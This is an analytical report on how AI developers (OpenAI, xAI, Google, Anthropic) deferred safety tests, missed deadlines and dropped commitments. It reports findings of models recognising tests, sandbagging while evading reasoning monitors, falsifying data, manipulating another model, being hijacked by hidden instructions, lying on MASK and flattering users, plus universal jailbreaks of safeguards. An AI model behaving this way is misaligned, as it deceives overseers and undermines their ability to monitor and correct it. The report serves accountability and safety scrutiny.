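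Neither organisation's result shows which model behaves better in general. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automatic reply as approval. AISI also switched off the filters meant to block this behaviour in the public version. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might have acted differently if it had believed the targets were real.

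The institute was still running follow-up experiments on that last question when the model was released. On 28 September, 25 days later, it still named the model's awareness of being in a simulation as the main limitation of its results, and judged it "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. On the published evidence, the question was only partly resolved by then.

| Outside test of GPT-6 Astra | State on 3 September | What appeared later |
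|---|---|---|
| AISI: simulated supply-chain attacks | Finished and summarised in the card | Fuller account with comparisons, 28 September |
| AISI: whether suspecting a simulation affects the model's behaviour | Under way | Still the main limitation on 28 September |
| AISI: whether the model can evade monitoring while working independently | Not completed | No article on the subject by 26 October |
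| Apollo Research: deception and sabotage | Finished after three days | No further results found |

The third row is probably the most important gap. OpenAI partly relies on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. AISI found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems with a difficulty rating of about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. Astra also obeyed instructions about what to include in its reasoning in 93% of cases, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. To learn whether Astra could use them to get past a monitor, AISI needed tests in which the model carries out long tasks with tools, but it could not complete those tests.

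OpenAI had run such tests itself. In one, its monitors caught every successful attack on a planted target when they could see both the model's actions and its reasoning. In another, OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test and hide it. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour. It still released Astra because its alignment tests indicated that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions.

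That justification depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests. Apollo Research also tested alignment, but it had three days with a near-final version and large-scale access to the model's reasoning for only two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in about half of all samples at Astra's highest setting, its reasoning suggested that it recognised it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. With more time, Apollo could have built tests that were harder for the model to recognise.

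### New tests after the launch

Some tests come after a release because they did not exist before it. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The results for GPT-6 Astra came out 89 days after its release, but they had not been deferred, since neither OpenAI nor AISI had promised them for the launch.

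They also support the judgements OpenAI had made earlier without them. By launch day it had placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.6 Sol below that level because the model could not carry out a complete attack on hardened targets by itself. The agreement is imperfect evidence because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended.

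The delay for GPT-6.2 Astra was in publishing the test results, which appeared about two weeks after the model went on sale. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a version from before the release (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from Turkey's public broadcaster). The British prime minister saw the results shortly before the public did. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the tested version had, and that customers who wanted wider access to its cyber abilities had to pass an additional security review.

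The two weeks still disadvantaged other organisations. When the results came out, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged them to reassess their defences at once and warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. The institute had expected the test to stay difficult for several months.

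## Findings marked for later work

When a developer discloses a problem and leaves it for later, readers can confirm that it followed through only if a later document reports how the problem was resolved, and often there is none. The developer may have replaced the model, so its next report covers a different one. It may have stopped tracking that kind of risk. Or it may never have set a date for the repair or named a person responsible, so no one can say the work is overdue.

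### Persuasion tests for deep research

Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the internet in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) is dated 2 February, and its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February, 23 days later. OpenAI first offered the tool to Pro subscribers and ran further tests before widening access.

Under the version of the Preparedness Framework then in force, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, including persuasion. It could release a model only if the model scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. Deep research scored Medium in all four categories.

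OpenAI used three persuasion tests. In the first, people graded replies to opinions posted on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their views. Replies from deep research and OpenAI's other models reached the 80th to 90th percentile, meaning a randomly chosen AI reply had an 80–90% chance of beating a randomly chosen human one. In the other two tests, deep research tried to manipulate GPT-4o, another AI model. Playing a con artist, it got GPT-4o to hand over money in 36% of conversations. In a game where it had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word, it won 24% of the time, compared with 62% for o3-mini.

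OpenAI rated deep research Medium mainly because it was slow, needed a lot of computing and had tight usage limits, so anyone planning a mass campaign would probably choose a cheaper model. OpenAI also conceded that its tests missed much of the real risk, which depends on how someone personalises a message, how widely they spread it and how often people see it.

OpenAI ran both manipulation tests without web access, so they could not show whether deep research would be more persuasive after looking up its target. The gap mattered for this model in particular because, as OpenAI warned elsewhere in the card, deep research could make it easier to assemble personal information about someone. OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse requests for private details.

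The company wrote that it was "actively working to reconsider our approach to persuasion". In the version of the card on its website, the company gives no date for this work, names nobody responsible for it and does not make API access depend on it.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle the risk through its published rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

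The new framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its challenges needed society-wide solutions. It did not go through the criteria one by one, but severity and immediacy are obvious obstacles. Propaganda rarely causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that anyone can trace to it, and it tends to work slowly. In February OpenAI had treated that slowness as a reason to look for better tests, because influence campaigns often rely on repeated exposure, but under the April criteria it counts against tracking the risk at all.

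Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it in its ordinary usage rules. Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought persuasion was one of the best parts of the first framework, since other companies' frameworks lacked it. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not even made it a "Research Category", a label for risks that the company does not yet track but promises to develop better tests for. Nuclear and radiological risks got that label. OpenAI could not fully assess those either, because it had no access to classified information.

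OpenAI's stated aim in reconsidering its approach was "to better assess real-world persuasion risks". It did reconsider, which loosely kept its word, and it says it still studies how persuasive its models are. But its April announcement contains no new way of assessing those risks.

The change made a practical difference that summer, when OpenAI announced in *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* that outside developers could use the deep research models and start research automatically from their own software. The main model's API version is dated 26 June 2025, 121 days after the system card. One of OpenAI's reasons for the Medium rating, the tight usage limits, was now weaker, because an API customer's limits depend on its usage tier. Another still applied, because the model cost $40 per million output tokens, which is expensive for mass messaging. A new assessment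 might well have given the same rating, but the framework no longer required one.

OpenAI followed up on a different warning from the same card. In February it had written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and that it was investing more in safeguards. In July 2025 it made a version of deep research available through ChatGPT agent, a tool that can act on a user's behalf. ChatGPT agent was OpenAI's first release at the High level in biology, and the company added biosafety controls for it. The card had set no date for the biological work either, but biology, unlike persuasion, stayed in the framework, which required OpenAI to have safeguards ready by the time a model reached the threshold.

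### The promised sycophancy tests

On 25 April 2025, ten days after it dropped persuasion from the framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to mental health. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

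Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that, before launch, expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because users who had tried it liked it. The company had data on the users' approval but no test that measured sycophancy, so the testers' unease had no score or pass mark behind it.

In two public statements, OpenAI promised several changes:

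- it would add sycophancy tests to its safety review, as FXStreet (2025) reported;
- it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*;
- it would try to announce even subtle changes that affect how people use ChatGPT;
- it would let more users try a model and comment on it before release, a step listed in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

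None of these promises had a date, but the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 was an obvious occasion for OpenAI to keep them. In the system card, OpenAI names GPT-5's main everyday version as the successor to GPT-4o and claims "significant advances" on several problems, including sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore returned to the problem within about three months, in a public safety report on the model that replaced the faulty one. It probably also had a sycophancy test by then, because claiming progress requires some kind of measurement. OpenAI made two promises about manipulation and flattery in early 2025, and it clearly kept this one better than the other.

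The promise to block launches is harder to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether a released model passed a strict test or whether OpenAI overruled a poor result, as it overruled its testers in April. The promise is also not covered by the Preparedness Framework, because sycophancy does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The framework therefore has no rule for who must review a poor sycophancy score or what must happen after one.

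Sycophancy was also less visible in a later report, OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its table of contents lists separate sections on health, bias, jailbreaks and accidental deletion of data, but none on sycophancy. Results may appear under a more general heading such as "Production Benchmarks", but a reader following the problem from one model to the next would have to search for them.

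### Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber warning

Google's warning about cyberattacks is easier to track across models because the company kept the same category and threshold. In the model card it updated during Gemini 2.5 Pro's preview, Google reported that the model had exceeded its early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the critical capability level above it. It reported the same result for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

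The appropriate response to a warning of this kind is to keep testing, because the safety margin that lets Google skip tests between rounds no longer applies once a model has passed the warning level. Google can't fix such a warning as it could fix a jailbreak. It ran new cyber tests on the May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and again on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On this evidence Google followed through, but it is hard to tell from the verdict alone how the risk is changing. "Past the warning level but below the threshold" applies both to a model that has barely passed the warning level and to one that has almost reached the threshold. Google gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same verdict as Gemini 3 Pro, even though it found the newer model more capable at cyberattacks.

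### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing autonomy test

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model had reached that threshold.

At the High level for cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires protection against theft of the model, misuse by people, and misalignment, meaning that the model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model in the company's own work. A misaligned model that is good at hacking might, for example, sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems.

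OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of the models its staff used could not stop harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", because it reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI had started this monitoring five months earlier, and it now covered all internal use of Codex through the standard tools.

OpenAI responded that the requirement did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. It wrote that the safeguards are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. The company said it had recently realised that the framework was "ambiguous" on this point and that it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

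The framework gives some support to this reading. Its table lists the risk associated with each threshold beside the required safeguards. The risk column describes a model that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific", which suggests that they apply only where the risk exists. A model that can hack but soon loses track of its goal is also much less of a threat to the company.

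But the safeguards column, where OpenAI states what it must do, contains no such condition. The release drew a legal complaint, and another part of the framework gives critics a further argument. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI might make in a Safeguards Report to show that a misaligned model is under control. This suggests that the company has to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the report, with evidence and a statement of the remaining risk. Under OpenAI's 2026 reading, a model that lacks autonomy doesn't need the report at all. The company also explained its intended meaning only when it released the first model to which the rule would have applied, so the explanation looks convenient even if it is sincere.

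The dispute matters more because OpenAI could not confidently show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. It had seen no evidence that the model had the ability, but this means little because the tests were weak.

The same report includes contrary evidence from an outside evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis and more than 50 million tokens. This shows that the model could work on a problem for much longer than a short test would reveal. It does not prove that the model can do so without direction, because the evaluator's experts took part in the work.

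Under the first version of its framework, OpenAI rated models on "model autonomy", and deep research got a Medium. In April 2025 it split that category in three. It continued to track AI's ability to improve itself, but moved long-range autonomy to the Research Categories because it thought its account of the danger was not yet mature enough. It promised to develop rigorous tests for these categories, but ten months later it still had none for long-range autonomy. By then, OpenAI's own interpretation was that whether it had to have misalignment safeguards depended on the results of such tests.

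The issue next appears in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card of March 2026, where OpenAI again relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench and again reported no evidence of long-range autonomy. It also made a new argument, that while monitoring similar models such as GPT-5.3-Codex at work inside the company, it had seen only a limited ability to stay coherent and keep pursuing a goal. Observations of real work are useful, and arguably better evidence than a benchmark, but these are hard to reconcile with the American centre's result unless the model did better under the centre's experts than in everyday use. They also concern an older model than the one the claim is about.

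In that card OpenAI did not repeat its note about the ambiguous wording, and it referred readers to the GPT-5.3-Codex card for the planned work on tests and safeguards. Such references make a promise easy to lose track of. Someone who reads only the newer card learns that OpenAI is "accelerating work", but has to open the earlier one to find out what the work is, and neither card gives a date for it. OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework by August 2026, which gave it a chance to clarify the ambiguous wording.

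### Known jailbreaks at launch

The GPT-5.3-Codex card also describes faults in the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had built a two-stage monitor, in which a fast program picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower model then judges whether a request or answer is too dangerous to allow.

Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on many different requests. They submitted 21 attempts and tried each on six forbidden requests. Six worked on all six requests, and 14 more worked at least partly. OpenAI wrote that the jailbreaks "are not blocking and will be remediated". In a second exercise of 2,151 hours, testers looked for dangerous material that the monitor had wrongly let through, and experts confirmed 132 cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. It worked on 77.8% of requests,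 with up to 200 tries for each.

OpenAI made a reasonable case for going ahead. The monitor was only one layer of protection, and someone who got past it could still lose their account when the company reviewed suspicious activity. OpenAI also expected to find and fix publicly known jailbreaks quickly. It noted that less skilled teams of testers had found no complete jailbreak, but this is limited reassurance because the people most likely to carry out a serious cyberattack are skilled.

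OpenAI did not say when the weaknesses "will be remediated", and a month later it had published a system card for a newer model. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards that spring, it found a general way around them in six hours. This may have been a new weakness, in which case OpenAI could still have kept its promise to repair the old ones. But if the aim was to make the safeguards hard for experts to break, any earlier repairs had not achieved it.

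### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its tests had found. With GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, the company had published the open problems, judged the remaining risk acceptable and promised to work on them later. The stakes were probably also higher for GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI had by then placed its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

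Cancelling a release protects the public from an unresolved fault better than any promise to fix it, but it may not protect the developer from its own model. The disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex concern use inside OpenAI, which can continue whether or not a model is released, as long as it has passed the company's internal review.

A cancelled release can also leave outsiders with less information to follow up on, because developers normally publish safety reports for the models they release. After cancelling the release of GPT-6.1, OpenAI published a report on the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It compared that model's accounts of its own work with those of GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model the public had used. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the comparison whether OpenAI had fixed the problems that stopped GPT-6.1.

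## Safety standards promised for a later date

A developer can use test results to decide whether to release a model only if it has said beforehand which results would stop the release. xAI promised such rules in February 2025 and published two of them six months later. At about the same time, it released a model that broke one of them, and it removed both in 2026. Anthropic promised to define its next safety level before it needed the one below, but changed the promise before the deadline.

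### xAI's three-month deadline

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, so its safety framework was due by the French summit of February 2025. It published an eight-page draft that month. xAI (2025) wrote in the draft that it planned to release an updated version "within three months".

*xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) both give xAI's deadline for the report as 10 May, following the watchdog group The Midas Project. Wiggers noted that xAI's official channels did not mention the deadline when it passed. The new version is dated 20 August.

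The overrun is 102 days if the three months began on 10 February, the date in the draft's file name. xAI (2025) made the same promise in a copy with 20 February in its file name, which would move the deadline to 20 May and shorten the overrun to 92 days. The earlier date is better because reissuing the promise did not extend the deadline. Gallagher counts six months from the Seoul deadline, which treats the draft as no framework. That is harsh but defensible, since xAI had left most of the draft's limits blank.

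xAI also restricted the draft to "future models not currently in development". Its later account of its training data shows how much this excluded. xAI (2025) gives September 2024 as the approximate start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1, so all four were already in development when the draft came out. Grok 4.1 followed in May 2025, but the August version had replaced the draft by the time xAI released it. The draft therefore never applied to any of these models. When xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, 60 days after the missed deadline and without a safety report, it had no published rule for judging the model either.

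### The limits that xAI left blank

In the draft, xAI listed the tests it might use and wrote "X%" where each limit would go, with an example beside it. Six tests measured knowledge or skill that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Five other measures covered honesty and the model's values, such as whether it favours outcomes that give it power.

xAI (2025) fixed only one of these eleven limits in the August version, the one on dishonest answers. Coverage of the draft's list was therefore 9%. xAI also added the limit of 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions, which it had not announced in the draft.

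The table compares the draft's examples with the Grok 4 scores that xAI later listed in its Grok 4.1 card. It leaves out the four measures of the model's values, which have no scores in that card.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4's score | Limit set in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 60% | None |
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87% | None |
| Repairing laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 50% | 76% | None |
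| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 47% | None |
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 30% | 43% | None |
| Cybersecurity knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% | None |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | Under 50% | 43% | Under 50% |

The limit that xAI kept was the only one of the seven that Grok 4 met. This looks like a standard fitted to the results, but xAI may have meant the draft limits for a model with its safeguards on, and it switches those off before testing for dangerous knowledge. That would help explain the draft's example limit of 65% on WMDP-Bio, since GPT-4, an older model, had already scored 82.2%. A company that relies on filters can reasonably limit what gets through them instead of what the model knows, as the 1-in-20 rule does. The 50% figure for MASK also goes back to the February draft, so xAI did not invent it in August to suit Grok 4.

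xAI did not specify whether the 1-in-20 rule applies to people who try to trick the system. Grok 4.1's filter stayed within the limit when users asked directly, but it missed 20% of biology questions and 12% of chemistry questions when users added text designed to fool it. The model may still refuse a question that the filter lets through, so these figures do not prove that xAI broke the rule.

xAI deferred part of the standard for cyberattacks again. It had worked with outside experts to identify the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should withhold help. For cyberattacks, it wrote that it was "still working on" a comparable list, and gave no date.

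xAI also made the limits less binding. In the draft, it called safeguards adequate only if a model's results stayed within the stated limits. In August, it removed that sentence but kept another stating that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a particular test reveals.

### How MASK measures lying

MASK uses 1,000 questions to test whether a model will say something it "believes" to be false. Evaluators put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and record its answer. They then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting and compare the two answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no in the neutral setting, it has lied. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly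 contradicts it.

A model with a dishonesty rate of 49% would meet xAI's limit of 50% but might still be honest much less than half the time, because it can also evade questions, and evasions don't count as lies. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, gives the example of Grok 2, which lied on 63% of the questions and answered honestly on 14%. Its remaining responses were evasive or fit neither category.

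The post also has a deeper objection, that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk xAI set the limit to reduce, which is humans losing control of a model. The test mainly measures whether a model will make a false statement when instructions push it to. A model with hidden aims could do well on it, especially if it recognised the test and behaved honestly for that reason. xAI concedes in the framework that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, yet the MASK limit was the only number it set for loss of control.

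A pass is worth little, for the reason given in the objection, but a fail is still significant because the limit was very lenient and xAI had set it as its own condition for deploying a model.

### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI published the safety report for its next model, a fast and cheap one for programming, six days after the framework. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, almost 22 percentage points over the limit. xAI thought its safety training might be partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every question that did not show a clear intention to do something forbidden.

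xAI gave two reasons for still considering the model safe to release. First, the model was less capable than Grok 4 in every dangerous area that xAI measured. It scored 28.7% on the virology test and 22.5% on the hacking exercises, about half of Grok 4's results or less. Second, xAI said the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for programming and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

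There is something to the first reason, since a dishonest model can do less damage if it is bad at hacking and biology. The second is weaker, and xAI undermined it in the same document. It wrote that people could use the model for general chat, through its API or inside a coding tool, and gave this as its reason for running most of the Grok 4 tests on it. (It left out the tests for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy.)

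The other results do not suggest that the model was safer when it worked independently. Hidden instructions hijacked it in 26.9% of attempts, compared with 2% for Grok 4, and it carried out 17% of openly malicious tasks, compared with 14% for Grok 4. xAI ran MASK without the software that lets the model act as a programming agent, so the 71.9% result may not reflect its honesty in that role, but xAI offered no better figure.

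The framework lists neither reason as an exception. xAI's criterion for "system deployment" was a dishonesty rate below 50%, whatever the model's purpose or ability. OpenAI did something similar when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and explained that a safeguard requirement had an extra condition. OpenAI at least raised the question of whether its framework applied, while xAI did not mention the 50% limit in the model card or invoke the clause that lets benefits outweigh a test result.

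The Information reported that the release breached xAI's policy. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch and had pointed out the violation, told the publication that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". xAI did not acknowledge the breach, but it published the score that revealed it.

xAI wrote in its announcement that it had publicly released the model a week before the official launch, under the codename "sonic", and had since replaced it with several new versions in response to feedback. This first public release came at about the same time as the framework. xAI ran the honesty test on the final version, so the card does not document the earlier versions that programmers had used.

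Another model may have broken the limit soon afterwards. Microsoft's product page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives Grok 4 Fast a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. Microsoft recommends turning reasoning on to reduce dishonesty. That helps customers who follow the advice, but people can also use the model with reasoning off, and in that form it would not meet the deployment limit.

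In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 lied at a rate just under the limit, both with and without reasoning. xAI said its honesty training had reduced the rate, but the rate was still higher than Grok 4's.

### The further limits never appeared

xAI twice wrote in the August framework that it planned "to add additional thresholds tied to other benchmarks", once for misuse and once for loss of control. It gave no date for either, but the successive versions show what became of the promise.

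| Version | Limit on MASK dishonesty | Limit on restricted questions | Promise of further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 2025 | Blank, with 50% as an example | None | Limits to follow in a future version |
| 20 August 2025 | Under 50% | Under 1 in 20 | Yes |
| 30 December 2025 | Under 50% | Under 1 in 20 | Yes |
| 30 June 2026 | None | None | No |

In December, xAI renamed the framework and stated that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI, but left both limits and both promises unchanged. It was also "still working on" the list of steps for cyberattacks. Six months later, xAI (2026) dropped the two limits and the promise of more, which had stood for 314 days without xAI adding any. The new version has no list of steps for cyberattacks and omits the earlier list for biological and chemical weapons.

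xAI's models scored worse on sycophancy while the limits it had promised were still missing. xAI had named sycophancy, along with deception, as a tendency that could raise the risk of losing control of a model. On its test of whether a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user, the rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without, but there was no limit for it to exceed. The rate fell to 4% or less for Grok 4.20, so xAI did deal with the problem, though its framework did not require it to.

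xAI did not fully apply the existing limit either. It offered Grok 4.20 in two modes, one of which has several copies of the model work together. xAI reported a dishonesty rate for the single-agent mode, on a modified version of MASK, but none for the other. It explained that the test's instructions interfered with those that each copy needs in order to do its part. The difficulty may be real, but the limit was still in force, and the company released one of the two modes without knowing whether it met it.

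The June version is better than its predecessors in some respects. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and lists events that may trigger a smaller one, such as an updated model or a serious incident. It also adds manipulation to the risks it covers and requires evaluation before public release. It refers to risk tiers, thresholds and a "margin of security", but gives no values for any of them. The final decision depends on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

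Because MASK is a poor measure of the danger, careful judgement could protect the public better than the old 50% limit did, but outsiders can see only the decision. In August 2025 anyone could compare the 71.9% result with that limit. After June 2026 a similar result would break no published rule. xAI still reports honesty scores, so readers can follow them from one model to the next, though they can no longer check them against a limit. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a section on a revised test, MASK-Rectified, and xAI corrected its MASK results five days after the date of the card.

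### Anthropic's undefined next level

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic defined ASL-2, which applied to its models at the time, and ASL-3. It also committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Under this commitment, Anthropic was supposed to have two things before it trained an ASL-3 model: capability thresholds for ASL-4, and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to ASL-4.

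In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The safeguards included programs that scan conversations for weapons-related content and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had updated its policy that month, but the policy still lacked some of the ASL-4 definitions the company had promised.

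When a journalist asked about this, Anthropic called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to its October 2024 rewrite, in which it had also disclosed lapses in its own evaluations. It said that since the rewrite, the levels had stood for increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and that it no longer had to define future levels in advance. It later added that the current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4.

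Anthropic's thresholds met only half of the original promise. They described dangerous abilities in general terms, and the detailed warning tests were missing. When Anthropic released the model, it announced that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 safeguards. It could reach that conclusion by comparing the model with its thresholds, but outsiders had no agreed tests to show how far below them the model was.

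Anthropic could also argue that it had not yet "reached" ASL-3, because it had applied the safeguards as a precaution, without determining that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for them. This reading fits the wording of the promise but not its purpose, since a company that can't tell whether its model has reached one level has even more reason to define the next.

Anthropic discussed the removal of this promise in a marked-up PDF linked from its web page on the policy's history. The page itself describes the major changes in each version but does not explicitly mention the removal, so most readers would not notice it. A spokesperson rejected the suggestion that the company could change its policy at any time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that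 Anthropic set up to hold it accountable. This procedure makes a careless change less likely, but it does not ensure that people who relied on an old promise learn that it was dropped.

Anthropic tied the promise to an event and changed the promise about seven months before that event arguably took place, so no overrun can be calculated.

### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic gave up a more important commitment in February 2026. Under earlier versions of its policy, it had to pause development if a model reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Gallagher considers this the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made, and reports that Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0. According to the news site Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

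Anthropic built the new version, in force from 24 February, around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its assessment of the risks and its plans for reducing them. It had already made a narrower promise of this kind with Claude Opus 4.5, when it said it would write sabotage risk reports for that model's more capable successors. These reports cover the risk that a model works against the people who use or oversee it. Anthropic then wrote one for Claude Opus 4.6.

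Outsiders can check a promise to publish a report more easily than a promise to pause, which applies only when the developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold. But a pause would have limited the risk directly, whereas a company can publish a report on time that describes a serious risk and still not pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has explained why Anthropic moved away from binding thresholds. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If evaluators had found that a model was over a threshold, the company might have had to slow down at ruinous commercial cost while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, also pointed to competition,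 telling TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while rivals were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky defends Anthropic's decision, but he admits that the people who found its models to be below the thresholds had a strong reason to reach that conclusion. Anthropic had asked the public to trust those findings. The pressure would have been greatest where the evidence was unclear, as it was for Claude Opus 4. His account does not show that any finding was wrong.

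Removing the pause was also not necessarily the only remedy. The pressure arises because the same company runs the tests, interprets them and is harmed by an unwelcome result. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. That would have made the findings more credible, but Anthropic would still have been at a disadvantage if it had to stop and its competitors did not.

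Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that policies of this kind "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing providers behind expensive models would not tolerate safety rules that reduced their returns. Anthropic's decision fits the prediction, although the company did not abandon the whole policy.

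### Changing a standard or missing it

Anthropic's open retreat is easier to defend than xAI's silence about Grok Code Fast 1. People who disagreed with Anthropic knew what it had given up and could argue with its reasons. xAI left its limit in place for ten months after breaking it, so anyone who read the framework but not the model card would have thought the company did not release models that lie more than half the time.

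A developer that may rewrite any rule once it becomes burdensome is not really bound by it. A revision is more credible if the developer makes it before knowing the next model's results and replaces the old rule with an equally clear one. Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite came well before Claude Opus 4, but it replaced a definite promise with a looser one. Version 3.0 reduced the commercial cost of admitting that a model is dangerous, which should make it easier to report findings honestly. But it did not settle what counts as dangerous, and Mowshowitz still had that complaint when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 later that year.

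## How outside trackers and critics documented the gaps

Anthropic reported its own three-day lapse in 2024, but outsiders were the first to point out many of the other missed dates and dropped promises. Watchdog groups, academics, bloggers and journalists compare what companies publish with what they promised, and ask about anything missing. Some also turn their findings into scores. The scores attract the most attention, but they mainly measure what a company had written or published by a certain day, so they reveal little about delays.

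### Grading the Seoul promises

When the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework passed on 10 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) launched the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a website that grades the sixteen original signatories. The group found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

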